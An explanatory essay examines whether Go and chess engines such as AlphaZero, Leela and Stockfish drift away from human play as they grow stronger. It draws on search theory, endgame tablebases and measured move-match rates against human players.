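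A program that chooses random legal moves plays badly and very unlike a person, so it will probably become more human-like as it learns the basics. Any drift away from human play would have to begin later, perhaps only above the level of the best human players, so results for weak programs can't settle whether it happens.

A growing distance from amateurs isn't enough to show that an engine is becoming less human, because professionals also play differently from amateurs. An engine that improves from club level to professional level should play less like club players even if it develops exactly as a talented human would. The fairest test of a superhuman engine compares its successive versions with the strongest humans available and checks whether its play keeps growing less like theirs after it has surpassed them.

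## What theory predicts when search gets longer

The simplest way to make a program like AlphaZero stronger is to keep its network fixed and run more simulations. Any change in its moves then comes from the search, not from the differences in training that complicate comparisons between versions of AlphaGo. The mathematics of the search also gives fairly definite predictions for this case.

### The selection rule

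At each step of a simulation, the program scores every legal move and follows the one with the highest score. Silver and colleagues give this rule for AlphaGo Zero:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N ÷ (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value that earlier simulations found for move a, here on a scale from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). P(a) is the move's prior, n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves in the position. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior or few simulations, and the constant c scales it.

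Suppose c is 1.25 and the program has run 100 simulations. Move A has a prior of 60 per cent, 80 visits and an average value of 0.50, so its bonus is 0.09 and its score is 0.59. Move B has a prior of 10 per cent, 10 visits and an average value of 0.52, so its bonus is 0.11 and its score is 0.63. The next simulation therefore goes to B. That visit lowers B's bonus slightly, and if B's average value also drops, A soon has the higher score again.

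The program has never tried a third move, C, which has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and a bonus of only 0.001. It won't visit C yet unless it starts C at a higher value than A and B have now.

### How long an unlikely move has to wait

An untried move has no average value, so the program has to assume one. Suppose it assumes 0.50 and the moves it has already tried are also worth 0.50. The bonuses of the tried moves shrink to about c ÷ √N each as their visits increase. The untried move's bonus is c × p × √N, where p is its prior, and it keeps growing because n(a) stays at zero. The two bonuses are equal when N = 1 ÷ p.

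The search therefore first tries a move with a prior of 1 per cent after roughly 100 simulations, and a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 after roughly 10,000. The constant c cancels out, so raising it doesn't make the search try these moves sooner.

AlphaGo Zero's training searches ran 1,600 simulations and would usually end before visiting such a move. AlphaZero's training searches were shorter, at 800 simulations. In its matches, however, AlphaZero had a minute per move, enough to examine nearly 5 million chess positions. The bounded-search objection is therefore much more plausible for short searches than for long ones.

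The wait gets far longer if the program assumes that untried moves are worse than the ones it knows. The bonus then has to make up the difference in value as well. If the difference is d, the first look comes after roughly (d ÷ (c × p))² simulations, so doubling the difference quadruples the wait. For a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 and a c of 1.25, when the tried moves are worth 0.50:

| Assumed value of the untried move | Simulations before its first look |
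|---|---|
| 0.50 | about 10,000 |
| 0.45 | about 180,000 |
| 0.25 | about 4 million |
| 0 (a certain loss) | about 16 million |

Programmers disagree about what value to assume for an untried move. *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) reports that the Go program ELF uses the best average value found so far, which is close to the table's first row. Jacob and colleagues use the average over all the moves tried. They point out that the choice can affect even very long searches, because a growing tree always has many untried moves in its deeper parts. *MiniZero* (2023) describes a program that, in board games, treats an untried move as if it had already tried the move once and lost. If nine tried moves average 0.50, an untried one starts at 0.45, which is the average with that loss included.

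Some programs treat untried moves as losses, including the one in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020). *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) explains that AlphaZero's setting confused people because the early papers started untried moves at zero, which means a draw if values run from −1 to 1 but a loss if they run from 0 to 1. When the Crazyhouse program treated untried moves as draws, it explored too much, especially in bad positions, where those moves looked better than the ones it had examined.

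The table also keeps c fixed for simplicity. *Chess AI* (2021) gives AlphaZero's formula, in which c grows slowly as the search goes on. With the growth rate the Crazyhouse developers used, the 16 million in the last row falls to about 1 million. AlphaZero could run that many simulations in 12 or 13 seconds of match play, but would never come close to that number in a training search.

### Search as a compromise with the prior

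A first look is only the start, because the program plays the move with the most visits. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out where the visits end up. They showed that the shares of visits approximate the policy y that maximises

average value under y − λ × D(prior‖y)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with natural logarithms. The search behaves as if it were looking for the best moves while paying a penalty for departing from the prior. The size of the penalty depends on the weight λ, where M is the number of legal moves:

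λ = c × √N ÷ (M + N)

Once the search has run more simulations than there are legal moves, the penalty weight λ falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so running 100 times as many simulations cuts λ to about a tenth. The prior's influence is therefore strong in a short search and becomes small as the search gets longer.

The best policy under this penalty gives each move the share

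share(a) = λ × P(a) ÷ (α − Q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, explain the formula in terms of the selection rule. The search always visits the move with the highest score, and each visit lowers that move's bonus, so the scores are pushed together. The formula gives the shares at which all the scores are equal, and α is that common score.

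In an example position with 250 legal moves and c at 1.25, one move has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and a value of 0.55. The usual move has the rest of the prior and a value of 0.50.

| Simulations | Penalty weight λ | Rare move's share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.975 |

The first row is unreliable. Grill and colleagues' limit on the difference between the real visit shares and the formula is 0.02 at 10,000 simulations but 0.71 at 100, which is too loose to be useful. The 0.29 also depends on counting an extra visit for every legal move, which Grill and colleagues do to simplify the mathematics. Frankston and Howard leave the number of legal moves out of λ. In their version, the rare move's share at 100 simulations is about 0.02 per cent, and the other two rows barely change.

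A bigger problem is that the formula treats the value of 0.55 as known, while a real search has to discover it. If the rare move's estimated value starts at 0.50, the move gets no visits until about 10,000 simulations. If its first visit then returns 0.55, its score rises well above the usual move's, and almost every further simulation goes to it. By about 20,000 simulations it has half the visits, and soon afterwards the program would play it, so roughly doubling the length of the search can turn an unvisited move into the chosen one. At a million simulations, its share of visits is 0.975, as the formula predicts.

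The network's first estimate of the rare move greatly affects how soon the search returns to it. If that estimate is 0.45, the search won't visit the move again until about 680,000 simulations. A sacrifice that pays off only many moves later could easily have this problem.

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) found milder versions of the problem when they tested Leela on chess endgames with three or four pieces. In one position, the network's policy gave the winning move the highest prior, but its value estimate was slightly better for a drawing move. The search chose the drawing move at up to 1,600 simulations and settled on the winning move only at about 2,700. In another position, both the policy and the value estimate favoured a drawing move, and the search took about 12,000 simulations to correct them.

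The number of simulations needed also depends on the size of the improvement. Once the search has accurate values, a very unlikely move that is better by 0.05 can receive half the visits within about 2,500 simulations. A move that is better by 0.01 needs about 62,500, and one better by 0.001 needs over 6 million. Longer search should therefore overturn habits first where they lose the most value. Many of the small improvements that Wu describes in smooth Go positions would need either an enormous search or a network that already favours them.

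### How self-play feeds discoveries back

Self-play can produce such a network through many short searches instead of an enormous one, because training repeatedly shifts the network's prior towards the search's visit shares. If a search raises a move from 1 per cent to 20 per cent and the network learns to give it 20 per cent in similar positions, the next search starts from there and may raise it to 80 per cent.

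The cycle can't improve a move that the search never visits. Grill and colleagues call this a weakness of AlphaZero's method, because some moves would need very many simulations to get even one visit. Such moves depend on the random noise in the training searches to be visited.

The noise distribution that Silver and colleagues used for AlphaGo Zero gives a few moves a lot of noise and most moves almost none. Suppose a move has a prior of 1 in 10,000 on a nearly empty Go board, with c again at 1.25. If untried moves start with the same value as the leading ones, it gets enough noise to be visited within 1,600 simulations in about 9 per cent of searches. If they start as losses, this happens in about 2 per cent of searches, which still gives such moves many chances over the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's first training run.

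For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues adjusted the noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game. But noise only gives a move its first few visits, and the network learns little from them if the resulting positions look bad.

The network doesn't learn everything it could from search either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined Leela's policy without search on chess puzzles that have one clearly winning move, and found 8,648 positions in which the network's intermediate layers had picked the right move but the final output was a different one. In 87 per cent of these positions, the right move began a line with a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. In 97 per cent of these positions, the network's value estimate was higher after the right move than after the one it chose.

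Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. When they weakened that preference by altering the network's internal activity, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. They also calculated that search, which supplies the policy's training target, would put nearly all its weight on the right move. In positions like these, longer search makes Leela's play bolder because its prior favours safe moves too strongly.

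However, the theory concerns distance from the prior, and Leela's cautious prior comes from self-play. AlphaGo's policy had learned from human experts, so when search moved its play away from the prior, the play usually became less human too. A program trained by self-play may already give a high prior to a move that people find bizarre, and a longer search could make it choose the move a person would play instead. The penalty keeps play close to human habits only if the prior is a model of human play, as it was when Jacob and colleagues used it.

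### Towards the best move

Even with a perfectly human prior, longer search doesn't favour moves just because they are strange. If the rare move in the earlier example were worth 0.45 instead of 0.55, its share would fall from 1 in 10,000 in the prior to about 1 in 51,000 after 10,000 simulations and 1 in 410,000 after a million, so the program's play would become more conventional as the search ran longer.

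How far a program departs from human play depends on how often the moves people usually choose are wrong. Suppose the most popular human move is the single best move in 70 per cent of positions, but on average only half of players choose it. A perfect player would choose the popular move at least 70 per cent of the time, so by this measure its play would look more typical of humans than an ordinary person's.

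Chess endgames are a good place to check this, because computers have solved every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. An endgame tablebase is a database of these solutions. To build one, programmers start from every checkmate and work backwards, marking the positions that lead to it by force, until only draws remain. The tablebase then gives each position's result with best play and the moves that achieve it. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post on the chess site Lichess, revoof announced the first free seven-piece set.

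Some of the solutions are stranger than anything AlphaGo played. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, reported a win in a record 243 moves. White has a king, rook and knight against a king and two knights, which players had generally considered a draw. The 243 moves count only up to a decisive capture. The six-piece record for reaching checkmate is 262 moves, compared with 115 for five pieces, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. For most of the solution, the pieces circle the board with no visible progress, and a grandmaster can follow the reasoning hardly better than a beginner.

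Extra pieces can make the solutions even stranger. In one position from ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases*, White has a material advantage and a pawn two squares from promotion. A strong player might guess that White is winning, but White needs 273 moves to reach a clearly won position.

People picked these wins from trillions of positions because they were the longest, so the wins are weak evidence of what perfect play is usually like. Some of their strangeness also comes from the objective, which is to reach mate or a decisive capture by the shortest route. A person with several ways to win would happily take a slower one that is easier to understand.

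Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases to measure how often people blunder. They collected positions with at most six pieces, about 24.6 million from amateur games online and 880,000 from tournament games between the world's strongest players. They excluded positions already lost and counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

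In a simple model that fitted the results well, top players were about 100 times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, and amateurs about 15 times as likely. If half the legal moves are blunders, the model predicts that top players will blunder about 1 per cent of the time and amateurs about 6 per cent. If nine-tenths are blunders, it predicts 8 and 38 per cent. In a few common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones, so some bad habits may come with experience.

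In these endings, then, a perfect player would rarely have to choose a different move from the world's best players to get the right result. It would have to differ from amateurs more often, mainly in positions where most moves lose. The error rate could be much higher in positions with more pieces, where even the best players may misjudge the result and no tablebase can be used to check their moves.

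Perfect play can also consist of ordinary moves. Experts generally believe chess is a draw with best play. If so, every opening move that keeps the draw is perfect by the tablebase standard, and two cautious club players could play a perfect game without any unusual moves. A perfect program could play the same moves or choose strange ones that are equally good.

Any drift caused by search should also level off as the program runs out of mistakes to correct. Haque and colleagues tested Leela on about 1.6 million positions with a queen against a rook. An early network made 141,104 mistakes without search and 3,750 with 400 simulations. A much stronger network made 4,011 without search and 46 with the same search. A longer search could still change many of Leela's moves in these endings, but with so few errors left, nearly all the changes would be from one sound move to another.

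## Measured agreement between engine moves and human moves

Researchers have measured how often engine and human moves match in a few series of successively stronger engines, and they mostly found that match rates rose and then levelled off. None of the series shows the steady fall that would occur if engines played less like people as they got stronger, though each covers only certain engines and players.

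### Chess engines and online players

Chess websites offer engines as practice opponents and usually weaken them by limiting how far ahead they look. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues studied whether an engine weakened this way plays like a weaker person. For each of nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, they took 10,000 Lichess games between players in that band. They excluded the fastest types of game and any move by a player with less than 30 seconds remaining, leaving about 500,000 positions per band. They then tested Stockfish at 15 search depths and eight versions of Leela from different stages of its training.

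| Engine version | Best match rate | Player band with that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela 1600 | 31.4% | 1100 |
| Leela 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 39.8% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 40.6% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |

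The numbers after Leela's name are the project's internal ratings, which use a different scale from the players' ratings. Each match rate is the highest across the rating bands, but this matters little for Leela because its rates barely varied between bands. Leela 2700, for example, matched about 40 per cent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

Much of the rise in Leela's match rate is unsurprising, because its earliest versions played almost at random. The last step, from a rating of 2700 to 3200, is more informative. Leela's match rate rose by almost six points over that step, and Leela probably overtook the best human players during it, since McIlroy-Young and colleagues describe a Leela rating of 3000 as superhuman. However, the moves it was compared with came from ordinary online players, and its agreement with grandmasters could have changed differently.

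Stockfish's match rate changed much less. It fell between depths 1 and 5, which the study doesn't explain, and then rose slowly. The rate at depth 1 may be high because such a shallow search relies almost entirely on the evaluation, which human experts had written by hand in the version tested. From depth 11 to depth 15, the match rate rose by only half a point, although the engine became considerably stronger. With so many positions, chance would typically shift these figures by only about a tenth of a point, so this small increase is probably real.

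At every search depth, Stockfish matched the moves of 1900-rated players best and those of 1100-rated players worst, so weakening it did not make it play like a weak person. Leela's weakest versions did match the weakest players best, but only by a small margin and with low match rates overall.

Agreement rises with strength partly because people usually try to play good moves. All the models McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested tended to match good human moves more often than bad ones. An engine that stops making elementary mistakes will therefore match human moves more often. Once it has few such mistakes left, further improvement should raise the match rate less, and could lower it if the engine starts avoiding mistakes that people make.

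McIlroy-Young and colleagues also measured how often the programs chose the same move. Leela 3200 and Stockfish at depth 15 did so in only 47 per cent of positions. Leela 3200 matched Maia 1900, the network they had trained to imitate 1900-rated players, in 63 per cent of positions. It matched Leela 2700, an earlier version of itself, slightly less often.

| Leela version | Agreement with Maia 1900 | Agreement with Stockfish, depth 15 |
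|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 28% | 23% |
| 1600 | 36% | 28% |
| 2200 | 45% | 35% |
| 3200 | 63% | 47% |

As Leela improved, it agreed more often with both Stockfish and Maia, the human model. Some of its agreement with Maia may come from their shared design, since McIlroy-Young and colleagues adapted Leela's network to build Maia. Still, these figures don't fit the idea that strong engines converge on a single style that people don't share. Stockfish at depth 15 agreed with Leela 3200 in 47 per cent of cases and with Maia 1900 in 46 per cent.

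Leela's rise did not reappear in *Maia-2*, which used the same benchmark but sorted the players into three groups.

| Players' rating | Stockfish, depth 3 | Stockfish, depth 9 | Stockfish, depth 15 | Leela 1500 | Leela 2200 | Leela 3200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 36.2% | 36.0% | 36.9% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 40.0% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 38.3% | 38.8% | 39.8% | 44.5% | 44.0% | 44.3% |
| Over 2000 | 40.7% | 43.3% | 44.6% | 48.7% | 47.1% | 47.8% |

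In the later test, the weakest Leela matched human moves slightly more often than the strongest. But the labels probably don't refer to the same programs as in the 2020 study. Leela 2200 matched at most 37.1 per cent of moves in any rating band in the 2020 study, but 44 per cent in the later test for players rated 1600 to 2000. The two teams almost certainly used different networks or search settings. Both results fit a curve that rises and then flattens if all three Leela versions in the later test were already past the early stage in which match rates climb quickly.

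In the Stockfish columns, deeper search increased agreement mainly with stronger players. Between depths 3 and 15, agreement rose by 3.9 points with players rated above 2000 but by only 0.6 points with players rated up to 1600. Testing only the weakest group would have suggested that extra depth made almost no difference.

### Professional Go players

In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues at Facebook (2019) rebuilt AlphaZero's method for Go. Their program started from random play and learned from about 20 million games against itself. Its network was updated 1.5 million times, each time using a minibatch of 2,048 positions. The team compared the moves chosen by successive versions of the program with those in 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015, before professionals could have learned anything from AlphaGo.

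The match rate climbed to about 46 per cent by around minibatch 125,000 and then stayed there, while the program kept getting stronger. Tian and colleagues measured its strength against an earlier program of theirs that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The new program was as strong as the earlier one after about a million minibatches, and by the end of training it was winning 60 per cent of its games against that program.

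Training took 16 days, and the program reached superhuman strength after nine. If training went at a steady pace, it passed minibatch 125,000 on the second day. Agreement with professionals therefore stopped rising long before the program could beat them, and it did not fall noticeably after the program surpassed them. This comes close to a fair test of the claim that programs play less and less like humans as they improve beyond human level, and the result counts against that claim.

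A program's play can change while its match rate stays constant. Suppose that late in training a program corrected tactical errors in one position out of 50 and so began to choose the professional's move there. If it also gave up a popular opening move in another position out of 50, its match rate would stay the same, but its openings would look stranger. Tian and colleagues measured agreement separately for three stages of the game and found that it rose later for the first 60 moves than for the next 120. But they report this breakdown only for the first 500,000 minibatches, so we can't tell from it whether the openings became less human later.

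It is also unclear how much search, if any, the program used for the 46 per cent figure. Tian and colleagues generally ran 1,600 simulations per move in their tests, but they say this comparison used "predicted moves", which could mean the network's first choice without any search. If so, the result shows that the network's policy did not drift, but not whether the complete program did.

Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero's network with a second network of the same design, which they trained to predict the moves of strong human players on KGS, an online Go server. The second network matched 60.4 per cent of the moves in test games from that server. On a separate collection of professional games, it predicted the moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did at successive stages of its training. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the player built on the human-trained network within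 24 hours of starting to train.

Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". The gap in prediction accuracy is weak evidence for that, though they may be right. When several moves are equally good, a network trained on human games learns which ones people prefer. Self-play provides no training signal for these preferences, so a network trained that way would predict human moves less well even if its strategy were the same as people's. The comparison is also little help in judging the effect of growing strength, because the two networks were trained for different objectives.

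In another experiment in the same paper, Silver and colleagues compared how well different network designs, all trained on the same self-play games, predicted professional moves. The newer type of network improved the predictions, but merging the policy and value networks slightly worsened them. Each change had added about 600 Elo points, so a program's strength alone doesn't determine how closely its moves match human moves.

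### Engine scores as a guide to the strongest players

The strongest online chess players are hard to predict with models of human play, but Carlson found that adding a chess engine improves the predictions. His program, Matilda, starts with the 16 most likely human moves according to Maia-3, a chess model from Monroe and colleagues. The engine Stockfish scores each move. A small network, trained on past games to estimate how much differences in these scores affect strong players' choices, then adjusts Maia-3's probabilities.

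In blitz games (a few minutes per player) by people rated above 3000, this raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. To test whether the engine was responsible, Carlson trained two smaller versions on the same data, one with Stockfish's scores and one without, and measured the average surprisal of the moves players made.

| Players' rating | Reduction in surprisal from Stockfish's scores | Reduction from Leela's scores |
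|---|---|---|
| 2800–2900 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2900–3000 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Above 3000 | 9.6% | 6.6% |

The engine scores helped more when the players were stronger. Without the scores, the extra training on strong players' games reduced surprisal by only about half a per cent compared with Maia-3.

Below 2800, the complete Matilda also improved on Maia-3 by only about half a per cent. This result doesn't test whether engines help predict weaker players' moves, because Carlson had no engine scores for the blitz positions in that range. He did have scores for slower games, where Matilda reduced surprisal by 6.8 per cent for players rated 2700 to 2800. Some of that improvement may come from adapting to slower games, since Maia-3 had learned only from blitz.

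In Carlson's counts, players rated above 2800 chose the move that Stockfish scored highest in 49 per cent of about 49,000 positions. Stockfish at depth 15 matched 41.1 per cent of moves by 1900-rated players in the 2020 study and 44.6 per cent of moves by players rated above 2000 in *Maia-2*. These figures suggest that people choose more of an engine's moves as they improve, although the three studies used different positions and Carlson kept nearly all the opening moves, which players often memorise.

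How far a perfect player would have to depart from typical human moves depends on how often those moves are wrong. Maia-3's top-ranked move was at least a pawn worse than Stockfish's best in only about 5 per cent of the positions. When it was that bad, players above 2800 avoided it 69 per cent of the time, and players above 3000 avoided it 83 per cent of the time. The best players therefore depart from typical human play in many of the same positions as an engine does.

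Most disagreements between players and Stockfish did not involve large mistakes. In 93 per cent of the positions where the player's move differed from Stockfish's, Maia-3's top move was within a pawn of the best move. An engine can therefore often differ from people by choosing a slightly better move or an equally good one.

Carlson repeated the experiment in Go, taking both the human model and the search scores from KataGo. The search scores made no measurable difference in predicting strong amateurs' moves. They reduced the surprisal of professionals' moves by 1.8 per cent for games from 2014 and 2015, and by 2.2 per cent for games from 2025. This difference between amateurs and professionals is uncertain because Carlson searched the amateurs' positions differently, which left about two-thirds of the candidate moves without a score.

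Carlson found that professionals in 2014 and 2015 chose KataGo's top move about 33 per cent of the time, far below the 46 per cent that Tian and colleagues found for ELF OpenGo with professionals from nearly the same years. Carlson used a small KataGo network, searched each candidate move separately with 150 simulations, and ranked the moves by expected points instead of visits. Any of these choices could change which move ranked first, so the gap does not establish that KataGo plays less like a human than ELF OpenGo. With the same set-up, professionals in 2025 chose KataGo's top move 36 per cent of the time, so agreement can also rise because human play changes while the engine stays the same.

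### Undetected engine use

All the chess figures come from games played online, where some people secretly copy moves from an engine. These copied moves make engines look more human than they are, especially strong engines, since cheats have little reason to use weak ones.

Cheating with engines probably had little effect on the 2020 results. Stockfish at depth 11 and Stockfish at depth 15 choose the same move roughly 70 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent of the moves by 1900-rated players had come from an engine that agreed with depth 15 at about that rate, the match rate for depth 15 would have been about 0.3 points higher. Cheating on this scale might explain part of the small increases between Stockfish's greater depths, but not Leela's 20-point rise.

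Above a rating of 3000, cheating is a much more serious concern. Carlson removed 2,892 accounts that belonged to engines or that Lichess had flagged, but some engine users presumably remained undetected. If they made 5 per cent of the remaining moves, and engine scores raised prediction accuracy on those moves from 50 to 90 per cent, overall accuracy would rise by 2 percentage points, a third of the gain Carlson reports.

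Several of his results suggest that cheating isn't the main explanation. In the test, 91 per cent of the 105 players rated above 3000 became easier to predict, so the improvement did not come from a few suspicious accounts. He also studied some accounts separately, including that of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. Matilda reduced the surprisal of Carlsen's moves by 6.2 per cent, whereas a version without engine scores increased it by the same amount. That comparison covers only 373 moves, and the two versions also differed in their other training.

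The Go results from 2014 and 2015 are better evidence because they come from official professional games played before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and before any program could have shown professionals how to improve. KataGo's scores still made those players' moves easier to predict. Carlson concludes that professionals had already found, through their own calculation, many of the moves an engine would choose.

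Honest players can also memorize engine moves, which would raise agreement without their calculating anything during the game. Carlson tested this by leaving out every position in which the same player had made the same move in the training data. Among players above 3000, in blitz and slower games together, Matilda's improvement over Maia-3 fell only from 21.9 to 20.9 per cent. The improvement was also smallest in the first few moves, where players rely most on memory.

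### Positions that are equal only for an engine

An engine evaluates a position as if both sides will play at the engine's level. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) compared people's results from positions that Stockfish 18 evaluates as equal with the results their ratings predicted. The study used 1,661 opening positions with evaluations within a tenth of a pawn of zero, which players had reached 16.1 million times in a sample of one month's games on Lichess.

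Many of the positions favoured one side, though typically by only about two percentage points of White's score. When Park divided the accounts into two groups, the positions that were better for White in one group tended to be better for White in the other. The side that did worse also spent more time thinking. People choose their own openings, so part of the effect could come from players who know a particular position unusually well.

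If some equal positions are harder for one side to play, engine and human moves could differ for reasons unrelated to the engine's strength. Suppose two moves both lead to positions that Stockfish evaluates as zero, but one of the positions is much harder for a person to play. People will tend to avoid that move, while Stockfish could choose either, and making its evaluation more accurate wouldn't change this.

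Park describes a finding by Regan and Haworth that people make larger errors when they have the worse position, and that these errors grow with their disadvantage. Since engines match good human moves more often than bad ones, their match rates will probably be lower when the player to move is losing. Two studies of the same engine could therefore get different results because one included more lopsided games.

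### Missing comparisons

None of these studies compared the moves of successively stronger chess engines with those of grandmasters in slow tournament games. The main test in the 2020 study included no players rated above the 1900s, and *Maia-2* put everyone above 2000 into a single group. Carlson studied much stronger players, but used engine scores to predict their play and did not compare weaker and stronger versions of an engine. The studies compared successively stronger systems with professionals only in Go, using versions from the training of ELF OpenGo and AlphaGo Zero.

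The engines tested are also well behind the current ones. The 2020 study used a version of Stockfish that still had a handcrafted evaluation and a generation of Leela from before its switch to transformers. Carlson used Stockfish 15.1, and the current version is 19. Monroe and colleagues show that their new network design makes Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger than its older design. They also used the new design for Maia-3, but they report match rates only for Maia-3 and other models that imitate human play. Leela's moves could have become more or less like people's as it gained those 100 points.

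The results also don't show how unusual the engines' other moves were. Carlson's method excludes the rarest ones, because it limited Stockfish to the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked most likely. People play one of those 16 more than 99 per cent of the time, but an engine might not. A move as unusual as AlphaGo's Move 37 could easily fall outside the list, and Carlson's counts would then record a more ordinary move in its place.

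The 2020 study had no such restriction, but its figures allow very different answers. Leela 3200 agreed with Maia 1900 in 63 per cent of positions and matched 46 per cent of the moves by 1900-rated players. If players made the shared choice 60 per cent of the time when the two programs agreed, Leela's moves in the other positions would have matched theirs about 22 per cent of the time, which would make those moves fairly ordinary alternatives. If players made the shared choice 70 per cent of the time, Leela's other moves would have matched theirs only about 5 per cent of the time. This calculation is rough because the 63 per cent covers all nine rating bands, but the answer depends heavily on how often players made the shared choice, which the study doesn't report. To settle the question, researchers would have to calculate the surprisal of each engine's moves and see how it changes from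 one version to the next.

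## What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero found during training

Match rates measure how often a program chooses the same moves as people, but not which human ideas it discovers, in what order, or which ones it later stops using. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are good cases for studying these questions because both started from random play, so any human ideas they came to use were ones they discovered themselves.

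### Corner sequences in Go

Go players learn joseki, which are standard sequences of moves for the corners of the board. Silver and colleagues looked for joseki in the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself during its three-day training run, and described games from several stages of the run.

| Hours of training | What AlphaGo Zero was doing |
|---|---|
| 3 | Trying greedily to capture stones, like a human beginner |
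| 10 | Playing a weak corner move more than any other corner sequence |
| 19 | Showing a grasp of territory, influence and which groups can survive |
| 36 | Outperforming AlphaGo Lee |
| 47 | Playing the 3-3 invasion more than any other corner sequence |
| 70 | Playing balanced games with several battles at once |

The weak move at 10 hours was probably the one the charts label "1-1 point", a stone on the corner point itself, where it surrounds almost nothing. At 47 hours, AlphaGo Zero favoured a sequence that is common in professional games, although it was already superhuman, having been stronger than AlphaGo Lee for about 11 hours. It switched only later to a variation that professionals had not known.

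Silver and colleagues also report when five joseki common among professionals, including the small avalanche, first appeared during training. Five examples are too few to show how much of human corner play AlphaGo Zero rediscovered, and a first appearance could be partly luck. The counts also leave out when in the game a sequence was played. This matters for the 3-3 invasion because AlphaGo had surprised people by invading so early.

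AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it with every move. Ladders are among the first things a beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. This may be because a ladder can last for dozens of moves. A person sees the pattern repeat and follows it to the far side of the board, but a short search may stop long before it reaches the stone that decides the outcome.

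The 40-day training run shows no sign of moving further from professional play overall. Its network predicted 51.3 per cent of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0 per cent for the three-day network, though the 40-day network was also about twice as deep.

Leela Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaGo Zero's method, had a similar history. 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version*, an enthusiast's analysis of its training games, follows two continuations of the 3-3 invasion. The simpler and more natural one appeared about a third of the way through training and was played most at about two-thirds. Leela Zero then shifted toward the other, which AlphaGo had also rated more highly.

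Some odd moves never disappeared completely. 361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* reports that fairly recent versions of Leela Zero still invaded at the 1-1 point about once in every 250,000 corner patterns. The likely cause is the deliberate randomness in the first 30 moves of each training game.

### Openings in chess

In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues checked the 12 most popular human chess openings, each played more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. AlphaZero discovered all 12 and played them frequently during training. This is good evidence that it arrived at well-known human openings, although the count covers all of training, including games by weak early versions.

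In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained AlphaZero several times, each from a different random seed (the number that determines the network's starting weights and other chance events). They tracked the network's policy, without search, over a million training steps.

To measure how varied the policy was, they used entropy:

entropy = −(sum over all moves of P(a) × log₂ P(a))

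A policy's entropy is the average surprisal of its moves under its own probabilities. It is zero for a player who always makes the same move and highest for one who chooses evenly among the legal moves. White has 20 possible first moves, so the maximum entropy for the first move is 4.32 bits, which is where an untrained network starts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues give separate results for three training runs in a longer 2021 version of the paper.

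| Player | First-move entropy | Equally likely moves that would give this entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained AlphaZero | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits | 7 to 8 |
| Humans, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top humans, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |

Human players widened their range of first moves over time, while AlphaZero narrowed its range during training. In the earliest recorded games, nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares (1.e4). Over the next few centuries, players added other first moves, especially the same advance with the queen's pawn (1.d4). The sample for 1400 to 1800 has only 135 games, but the later samples are much larger. AlphaZero began by treating all 20 possible first moves alike, including the bad ones, and then discarded most of them.

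The trained AlphaZero still varied its first move more than modern experts do. Some of this variety probably came from random noise in its training games, which the network partly learned to imitate. Suppose a player chooses the four most popular first moves 45, 35, 9 and 8 per cent of the time and spreads the remaining 3 per cent over the other 16. The entropy of these choices is about 1.9 bits, close to the modern human figure. Replacing a quarter of them with random moves raises it to about 3.0 bits, roughly AlphaZero's level. The real effect is probably smaller, because the search filters out some of the noise before the network learns from it. Even so, the gap between 1.87 bits for modern experts and 2.8 bits for AlphaZero is only weak evidence that AlphaZero rated more first moves highly than people do.

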